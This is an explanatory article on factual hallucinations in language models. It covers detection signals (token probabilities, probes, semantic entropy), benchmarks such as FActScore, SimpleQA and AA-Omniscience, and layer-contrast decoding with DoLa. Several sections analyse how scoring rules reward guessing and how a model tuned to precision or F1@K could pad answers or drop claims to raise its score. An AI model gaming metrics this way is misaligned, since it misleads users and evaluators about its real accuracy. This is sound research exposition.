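# Reducing factual errors in language models with internal signals and agreement across samples

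## What a factual hallucination is and what signals a model gives about it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. A biography of a minor politician, for example, may give the right party and the wrong birthplace in the same even tone. Researchers call a model's fluent but false statement of fact a hallucination. One way to reduce hallucinations is to give the model outside documents to draw on. Another is to use only signals from the model itself: the probabilities it gives to words, the numbers inside its layers, and whether it repeats an answer when asked the same question again.

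In earlier research on summarization, "hallucination" meant a departure from the source document, so a true sentence could still count as hallucinated. For biographies and trivia questions, the standard is whether a statement is true of the world. Usage still varies. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The other definitions could include answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1962", where the hedge warns the reader of a possible error.

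Models make such errors because of incentives as well as gaps in knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing hard exam questions, because training and the usual tests both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If many hallucinations are guesses, the computation behind them may differ from the computation behind a well-learned fact.

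### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model), and each layer revises them. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this process as the gradual refinement of one representation, which means that hidden states already contain information that can be read before the last layer.

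After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, the raw scores of each possible next token. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{s_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{s_w/T}}$$

Here $s_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called temperature.

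Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and is the usual baseline. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most probable one. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1, 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.5, and 0.62 and 0.38 at temperature 2. With either method, the program adds the chosen token to the text without checking the text for accuracy, then runs the model again for the next token, so a wrong birthplace in the first sentence becomes part of the input for the second.

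### Guesses that change and errors that stay

A model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (wrong) on the next, with identical instructions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. The paper distinguishes these from cases where a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data repeated a common misconception. Sampling more answers to the same question reveals arbitrary errors, because the answers vary, but not consistent ones. In the extreme case, called a self-consistent error, the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

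Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a plausible explanation for stable errors in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person named Brenda Johnston may complete "was born in the city of" with "Portland", which is a guess. Given Barack Obama, a model may falsely answer "Chicago" because the training text links him with Chicago so often. The model produces this answer through the same internal process that produces true statements about him.

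To separate the two, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer position and measured how far the predicted probabilities shifted. A large shift meant that the answer had depended on associations with the name. Of 12,293 prompts put to LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 gave correct answers, 1,406 gave errors driven by association, and 7,381 gave errors with little connection to the subject. The association-driven errors made up about 1% of answers on the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 14% on the most-viewed. They did not resample the answers to check whether the model would repeat them. Association-driven errors like the Chicago one seem the most likely to repeat, and they are more common for the people users are most likely to ask about.

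A third way to sort errors is by whether rewording the question fixes them. Kim and colleagues tried paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings on trivia questions that two mid-sized open models had got wrong. In 62% of cases at least one variant produced the right answer, in 36% none did, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues call the errors that no variant fixes "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors. Even when no variant produces the right answer, the wrong answer can vary, since a model with no information about a person can name a different wrong town each time.

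### What token probabilities show

The cheapest signal is already there when the model writes. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate it with two openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probabilities spread over many professions, and whatever token comes out is close to a guess. For a sentence of $J$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_J$, two simple scores are

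$$-\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \log p_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_j\,(-\log p_j).$$

The left-hand score averages the surprise over the sentence, and the other picks out the least likely token, which is often part of an invented name or date. A related score, the entropy of the next-token distribution, also takes into account the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose.

Token probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split among them, so a model can appear unsure when only the phrasing is uncertain. A model can also give high probability to every token of a false sentence, which is worse for the user.

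### What hidden states show

One of two common ways to read a hidden state is layer projection, usually called the logit lens. It applies the model's final step, which produces logits, to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This gives a provisional next-token prediction, as if the model had stopped there. On GPT-2, these predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final one through successive layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the technique is less dependable elsewhere, systematically favouring some vocabulary items until the very end of the network and working poorly on models such as BLOOM and OPT 125M. A method that compares layers has the same weakness to some degree.

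The other way is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as whether a claim is true, from hidden states. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the simplest form:

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top u)$$

Here $u$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer and token position, $w$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, which is $\hat p$, the estimated probability of a hallucination. Researchers collect answers, label them right or wrong, and fit $w$ to the labels. The token position can be either at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or near the end of the answer.

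A probe may learn something other than whether an answer is true. Cheang and colleagues tested detectors on LLaMA, including some that read internal signals. The detectors separated correct answers from the Brenda Johnston kind of error with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) For the Obama kind, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69. The researchers interpret this to mean that hidden states mainly record whether the model is recalling something, and the results fit that interpretation well.

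### What agreement across samples shows

Self-consistency is agreement in meaning among several answers that one model gives to the same prompt. To measure it, a program samples $N$ answers and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in one group when each entails the other in the context of the question, and they use a second language model to judge entailment. If group $k$ holds $n_k$ answers, write $p_k = n_k/N$. Then

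$$\text{agreement score} = \max_k p_k, \qquad \text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The agreement score is the share of answers in the largest group. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over all the groups. The version described here counts the answers in each group, so it needs only their text. The original estimator weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to its answers. The two versions perform about equally well.

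Take ten samples for a politician's birthplace, of which seven name Leeds, two name York and one names Hull. The agreement score is 0.7. The entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Had the three minority answers named three different towns, the agreement score would still be 0.7 but the entropy would rise to 0.94. Ten different towns would give an agreement score of 0.1 and an entropy of 2.30. Ten answers of "Leeds" give an agreement score of 1 and an entropy of 0, whether or not the politician was born in Leeds.

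Grouping answers by meaning can make mistakes. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a hallucination. Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person rarely cover the same facts in the same order. The usual approach is to split the text into atomic claims, which are single checkable facts, and test each one separately.

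### What each signal costs

| Signal | Access needed | Labelled data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the output tokens | None | One generation |
| Layer projection | Hidden states and the final matrix | None for the logit lens | One generation, plus a projection for each layer read |
| Probe | Hidden states | Answers marked right or wrong, for training only | One pass, plus a few milliseconds |
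| Agreement across samples | Text only | None | Several generations, plus comparisons of meaning |

The choice of signal often depends on how much access one has to the model. Anyone with a chat window can sample ten answers, but only the developer or users of a model with published weights can read its hidden states. When Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-4 did not expose even its token probabilities, so they needed the counting version of their method.

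Sampling requires little, but it is slow. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, estimate that it usually takes 5 to 10 times as long as generating a single answer. They cut generation time by up to a factor of three by reusing computation where samples begin with the same words. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HaluNet*, timed detectors on Llama3-8B, using questions that came with a supporting passage. Their own detector, which reads token probabilities and hidden states from one generation, took about 98 seconds per hundred answers. Generating the answers for methods that compare several samples took 727 to 760 seconds. Reading the internal signals takes little time compared with generating an answer. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, measured under 7 milliseconds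 for a probe and more than four seconds for generating the answer. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), an experiment on one consumer graphics card took four to eight hours, most of it spent on the sampling baselines.

A probe needs labeled examples before it can be used, and may need new ones when the subject changes. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the final hidden state did worse on questions that differed from those in its training set.

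### The evidence that models partly know what they know

The idea that a model carries usable information about its own reliability dates from the years around ChatGPT's release. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. It began with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

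They then tried two forms of self-assessment. In the first, the model answered a question, saw its answer again, and chose between "True" and "False". They used the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. This worked better when the model also saw several of its other samples, an early sign that agreement between samples is informative. In the second, they trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how often its samples would be correct. This predictor reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a story-completion test that was not in its training. Adding such tasks to the training raised the second figure to 0.85, so the model had the information, but training on trivia alone did not teach the predictor to use it on other tasks.

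The model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model toward answers that people prefer and has since been widely used to train chatbots. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this in the researchers' tests, but they warned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that no temperature setting could fix.

Manakul and colleagues showed that text alone could be enough to detect factual errors. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly biographies, and marked all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained an error. For each passage they drew 20 more samples and asked a language model whether each sample supported each sentence. This check scored 67 on a 100-point precision–recall measure for picking out the accurate sentences, against 54 for the best score from token probabilities and 27 for chance.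 Its ranking of whole passages correlated with human judgement at 0.78. The correlation rose to 0.86 when they replaced the samples with the real opening paragraph from Wikipedia, which gives a rough idea of how much a model's own samples leave out.

Farquhar and colleagues made the method more rigorous by measuring disagreement among the meanings of sampled answers, which is called semantic entropy. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy over token sequences, the "True or False" method and the hidden-state classifier all scored between 0.69 and 0.70. The test counted every wrong answer, including errors the model repeats across samples, which semantic entropy cannot detect, so 0.79 probably understates how well it catches guesses. The overall figure is still the fairer one for users,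 because both kinds of error affect them.

Later work has narrowed the lead of sampling methods. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained probes on the hidden states of the question, before the model generated an answer. The probes were trained to predict the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong, a finer label than right or wrong. On questions from the SQuAD reading test, the AUROC was 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.78 for Gemma-4-E2B, on average about 4% below the best methods that also use the answer. Middle layers carried the most information. Each model and question set had its own probe, so these scores do not settle the old problem of whether probes transfer.

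*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) detects errors without training a classifier. It collects the hidden states of a text at one layer into a matrix and counts how many independent directions of variation are nearly as strong as the strongest. A high count marks the text as suspect, on the hypothesis that a claim that conflicts with what the model has learned produces competing activity. Raimondi and colleagues state that the score can work only where an error affects the hidden states in this way.

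Researchers still disagree about how much that excludes. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods and found that internal signals did better than agreement across samples or verbal hedging at detecting errors that persist however the question is reworded. That seems to contradict the near-chance results on Obama and Chicago. The most likely explanation is that "never right" covers both cases where the model has no information about the subject, which hidden states reveal rather well, and cases where it has a strong false association, which they mostly do not reveal.

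### Where a signal can act

The simplest way to use a warning is to abstain, which means declining to answer or leaving the claim out. Abstaining only reduces the number of statements, so to get more true ones, the system has to use the signal to change what the model writes.

A decoding method can try to correct factual errors as the model chooses each token. It can compare the predictions of earlier and later layers and adjust the logits before the choice, or shift the hidden states in a direction that a probe has linked with truth. The model generates the text only once, with little extra computation, but the method has to make each correction before the rest of the sentence is written.

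A program can instead generate several complete samples, then choose one or write a new answer from the claims on which they agree. This uses more evidence but requires extra samples for every question.

Training moves that extra computation to an earlier stage. Developers can rank a model's own answers by agreement or by a probe's score, then adjust the weights. They can fine-tune on preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked as better), as in direct preference optimization (DPO), or use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Afterwards the model answers once, without extra computation. Training also builds the signal's mistakes into the weights. If the score ranks a false answer the model often repeats above a true one it gives less consistently, training makes the false answer more likely.

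## How factual accuracy is measured on biographies and question answering

Researchers test whether a method makes a model more accurate by counting the model's false statements with and without it. This is easy for a question with a one-word answer but harder for a biography, because a biography contains dozens of claims and usually some of them are true.

### Scoring a biography claim by claim

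Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, devised the biography test that much later work has adopted. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. They set refusals aside. A language model split each biography into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then looked for each claim in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of a biography $y$ is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports:

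$$f(y) = \frac{\text{supported claims in } y}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$, the fraction of supported claims in a biography, over all the biographies it writes, excluding refusals. A biography with 30 claims, 18 of them supported, scores 0.60. Marking whole sentences as true or false would be much less precise, because the average sentence in ChatGPT's biographies held 4.4 claims, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

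In 2023 ChatGPT scored 58% and the older InstructGPT 42%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored only 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became rarer in training text. Statements later in a biography were also less accurate. Min and colleagues suggest this is likely because biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which training text repeats often, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

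Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the paper also introduces an automatic checker, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to decide whether each claim is true. When ChatGPT judged the claims in its own biographies, it estimated their accuracy at 90% without the passages and 65% with them, while the human count was 58%. The closest estimate, 58.7%, came from a small LLaMA model combined with a second check based on word probabilities. ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported ones, while the LLaMA combination's mistakes in both directions roughly cancelled out.

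This kind of estimate is good enough to rank models whose accuracy differs widely. It is less reliable for evaluating a method that corrects a few claims per biography, because its mistakes may not cancel out in the changed text and a different judge may favor a different method.

### Precision and the amount said

FActScore measures precision, the share of claims in a model's output that are true, and does not account for omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession. In their 2023 comparison, two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40%, even though Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 46. An Alpaca biography therefore contained roughly 7 true claims and 10 false ones, and a Vicuna biography roughly 18 true and 27 false. Min and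 colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the rate of refusals alongside the score.

LongFact, which a Google DeepMind team published in 2024, scores answers partly on how much information they contain. Its prompts call for long answers on many subjects, including 38 topics in the part about specific objects. Its checker, SAFE, splits an answer into claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and looks for evidence with Google Search. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a cheaper version that searches Wikipedia instead. This version's counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82, so the choice of source seems to matter more for rejecting a claim than for confirming one.

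No one can list every fact that a good answer should contain, so the usual kind of recall is out of reach. LongFact's substitute is a fixed target, $K$, which *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the number of supported facts a user wants. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, give the formulas. If an answer makes $N$ claims and $S$ of them are supported,

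$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

and the last score is 0 when $S = 0$. Here $P$ is precision, $R_K$ is recall at $K$, and F1 at $K$ is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low.

With $K$ set at 128, an answer with 80 true claims and 20 false ones has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 80/128 = 0.625 and an F1 of about 0.70. An answer with 20 true claims and 1 false one has a higher precision, 0.95, but its recall is only 0.16 and its F1 about 0.27. A method can therefore raise a model's precision just by getting it to make fewer claims, and a model trained on precision can learn to do this.

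F1 at $K$ has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model is unsure whether to add one more claim. The addition raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be true than the answer's claims are on average, which for the longer answer means above 80%. For F1 the bar is much lower. While an answer has fewer than $K$ true claims, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{N+K},$$

and a little algebra shows that an extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is above half the current F1. For the longer answer that is 35%. A model tuned to this measure would do well to include claims that are probably false.

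The choice of $K$ can also determine which answer scores higher. At $K = 20$, both answers have full recall, and the short one scores 0.98 against 0.89 for the other. Researchers choose quite different values of $K$. *FactAlign* uses 100, while Marinescu and colleagues use 32 for biographies and 22 for questions from a history forum, close to the average number of claims in the answers. This makes F1 scores hard to compare across papers. Precision together with the number of true and false claims per answer is less compact but much easier to interpret.

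### Where claim-based scores go wrong

Wikipedia does not contain every true fact about a person, so a checker has to decide how to treat claims it does not mention. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven counted as errors mainly because the page did not mention something it might be expected to mention. One of these was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which may well be true. Three more were annotation errors, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. For instance, one writer's work for the newspaper *Românul* appears on the newspaper's page but not on his. Thirty claims from one system is a small sample, but the problem is probably worse for obscure people with short pages, whom models get wrong most often.

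Searching the whole web fills some of these gaps but brings in sources that disagree, and FActScore assumes that sources don't conflict. Marinescu and colleagues built a checker that instead weighs the retrieved passages against one another. In their example, one passage supports a claim and a second contradicts it more strongly, so the checker gives the claim a 0.32 probability of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59, which changes the verdict from false to true.

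A second weakness is that every claim counts equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the test, keeps this assumption. A biography with ten substantial claims, six of them true, scores 0.60. Adding ten safe claims, such as that the politician was a person, had a career and held political views, raises the score to 0.80, although the reader learns nothing more and the four errors remain. Repeating a true claim has a similar effect unless the checker removes duplicates. F1 at $K$ does not prevent this, because padding raises recall as well as precision. Equal weighting also means that a wrong date of birth lowers the score as much as a wrong criminal conviction.

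The step that extracts the claims can also introduce mistakes. A careless split of "she studied in Paris and later moved to Rome, where she died" may produce "she died in Paris", and the checker then marks an error that isn't in the biography. If a split turns "may have been born in Leeds" into "was born in Leeds", the claim is scored as if the model had expressed no uncertainty. Pronouns and partial names cause similar trouble, which is why SAFE rewrites each claim before searching.

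Claims also depend on each other. If a biography includes an invented novel, claims about the novel's plot and sales have nothing to match in Wikipedia. Min and colleagues' annotators marked such claims as irrelevant. About one in ten of ChatGPT's claims were irrelevant, mostly for this reason. Irrelevant claims still count in the score's denominator, so a single invention can lower the score several times.

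### Short-answer tests

Questions with short answers avoid most of these problems, because the answers don't need to be split into separate claims and leave little room for padding. The three question sets that appear most often in work on hallucination test rather different things.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. People answered 94% of them truthfully, while the best model at the time answered 58% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, possibly because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly from human text.

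There are two ways to score TruthfulQA. In the first, the model writes an answer and a judge rates it separately for truth and informativeness. The informativeness rating is necessary because "I have no comment" is never false, so a model could get a perfect truth score without answering anything. In the second, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to a list of true and false answers. This takes little compute and needs no judge, but a model that gives the true answer on a list a higher probability may still write something else when it answers freely.

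TruthfulQA is useful here because it tests common misconceptions, which a model is likely to repeat in every sample, so checking for agreement would not catch them. It is a poor measure of how often a model invents details such as a birthplace. Its questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may well have been trained on them.

TriviaQA is closer to a test of plain knowledge. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built it to test reading, using 95,000 question-and-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts and about six evidence documents per question. Work on hallucination usually leaves out the documents, so the model has to answer from memory. Many of its wrong answers are then guesses, which suits methods based on uncertainty. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the test as saturated, meaning that strong models answer so many questions correctly that it hardly separates them. TriviaQA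 is still adequate for comparing two versions of a small open model.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA as a harder replacement. They collected its 4,326 questions, each with a single indisputable answer, against GPT-4's responses to make them difficult. A low score on SimpleQA is therefore little evidence of how often a model is wrong on ordinary questions. Its main advance is to grade answers as "not attempted" as well as correct or incorrect.

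The summary score for SimpleQA is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong and declines 20. The shares are 0.40 and 0.50, and the score is 0.444. If the model instead guesses on those 20 and gets five right, both shares and the score become 0.45. The score rises slightly even though the model gives 15 more wrong answers. As with F1 at $K$, a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score.

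None of these tests measures how accuracy changes over the length of a text, so they would not detect the decline that Min and colleagues found towards the end of a biography. A method that works on TriviaQA still has to be shown to work on long answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

SimpleQA's summary score modestly favors guessing, and ordinary accuracy favors it much more. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stronger incentive is a main reason hallucinations persist through the later stages of training. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is.

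When a test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, a model that always guesses ranks higher than one with the same knowledge that declines when it is unsure. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select the model that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its grading guide such an answer may still score lower than one that contains hallucinations.

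Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text has 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure expects $0.80 - 0.20 \times 3 = 0.20$ points and should answer. At 75% it expects exactly 0, and at 60% it expects $0.60 - 0.40 \times 3 = -0.60$ and should decline. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9.

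Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that test instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, because a model without that information cannot determine when to stop guessing. They also want mainstream tests, such as those for coding, to include the threshold, because one more specialized hallucination test will not outweigh dozens of tests that reward guessing.

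The argument about incentives seems sound where scoring is concerned. How much of today's hallucination it explains is less certain, because that depends on how closely developers train towards such tests. The proposal also assumes that a model can tell an answer with an 80% chance of being correct from one with a 60% chance. If the model is almost completely confident in a false answer, no penalty will make it decline, but the penalty will make its score reflect the harm.

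### Where leading models stand

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them against leading models. The tested model has no search or other tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

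With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the numbers of answers in these four grades, the two scores that matter most are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%, though this is not in its instructions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 60% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 60% of those questions and declined or was partly right on the rest. It does not mean that 60% of all the model's answers are false.

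A model can get a worse rate by learning more. The table shows three invented models on 1,000 questions, with no partial answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 500 | 200 | 300 | 40% | 30 | 29% |
| The same model after learning 200 more answers | 700 | 200 | 100 | 67% | 50 | 22% |
| A cautious model that knows little | 200 | 100 | 700 | 12.5% | 10 | 33% |

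The second model makes no more mistakes than the first, but its rate rises from 40% to 67% because questions it previously declined are no longer in the denominator. The cautious model has by far the best rate, but the answers it does give are more likely to be false.

Something similar happened with two real models in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest share it had measured, against 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. But wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24% of all questions, much less than the nine-point rise in the hallucination rate, and the net scores were level.

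In October the firm introduced a revised version with 3,000 questions. It had removed questions that had become too easy, so the newer scores are not comparable with the older ones. At the end of that month, two Google models had the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon with 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon also had the best net score, 54. Fable 5.1 was still the most accurate, with 68% of answers correct and a net score of 46. These figures imply that Carbon was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%, while Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22%, more than four times as many.

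In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test but gave it a hallucination rate of 59%. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. When the test began in 2025, the most accurate models also had high hallucination rates. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, and had rates of 81% and 64%. Leading models know much more than they did a year ago, but some of them still guess on most of what they do not know. Google's results show that a model can know a lot without guessing this often.

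The revised test also has some of the effect that Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis now includes it in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. If a model gets 60% of the questions right, gets 20% wrong and declines to answer 20%, answering one more question raises its expected ranking score only if the chance of being right is above roughly 77%. This gives developers who care about the ranking a fairly strong reason to teach a model to decline, at least on this part of it.

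## Contrasting a model's layers while it writes: DoLa

A model that declines to answer avoids an error, but the user still lacks the fact. Sometimes the right token is only slightly less probable than the wrong one, for example when the final layer gives them 40% and 50%, and a change to the decoding step could be enough to correct the output. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", introduced the best-known method of this kind. As the model writes each token, DoLa compares the final layer's prediction with a provisional one from an earlier layer and favors the tokens whose probability has grown most between the two. It requires no training or extra samples, but it does require access to the hidden states.

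### The hypothesis that facts arrive late

Research on BERT, an older and smaller language model, had suggested that early layers mostly track features such as parts of speech and that later layers carry more information about meaning. Based on this and similar work, Chuang and colleagues hypothesized that a model adds factual knowledge in its later layers. They illustrate this with a question about the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises in the later layers, while the probability of "Seattle", a plausible wrong answer, stays about the same from layer to layer.

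To read the earlier layers they used layer projection, the logit lens. If $h^{(j)}$ is the hidden state at layer $j$ and $\phi$ is the model's final step, which produces logits, the provisional prediction is

$$q_j = \text{softmax}\big(\phi(h^{(j)})\big).$$

The final layer, $N$, gives the model's ordinary prediction, $q_N$.

They measured how far each provisional prediction was from the final one with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $A = (P+Q)/2$, it is

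$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{A(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{A(x)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they have no token in common.

LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model, answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The divergence from the final layer stayed high into the last few layers at "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". It was small from the middle layers onward at words such as "was" and "the", and at words copied from the question. In a larger check on about 3,250 labeled examples from a name-recognition dataset, layer 0 (the word embeddings before any processing) differed most from the final layer for 76% of tokens outside names. For tokens in names, the layer that differed most was layer 0 in 36% of cases and layer 20 or higher in 59%.

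These results are good evidence that the model settles on names in its later layers. They don't show that changes in those layers favor true names over false ones, because neither check compared the two.

### How DoLa chooses a token

For each new token, DoLa goes through four steps.

1. It projects the hidden states of a set of candidate layers. For LLaMA-7B the set is either the lower or the upper half of the layers, and only the even-numbered ones. Chuang and colleagues chose the half for each task on validation data.
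2. It picks the candidate layer $M$ whose prediction has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final one.
3. It drops implausible tokens. A token $x$ stays only if $q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w)$, with $\alpha = 0.1$, so its final probability has to be at least a tenth of the top token's.
4. It gives each remaining token the score
$$F(x) = \log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$
and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax.

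Both sides of the filter's condition in the third step use probabilities from the final layer. Some later papers print a different probability on the left side, which would make it a different filter.

The softmax of a log ratio is the ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios, so the method is easy to work through by hand. The table shows two cases with the same final probabilities. Each share is a fraction of the two tokens' total.

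| Case | Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | Share after the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer favors the wrong token | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 22% |
| | Right | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 78% |
| Early layer favors neither | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 | 56% |
| | Right | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 | 44% |

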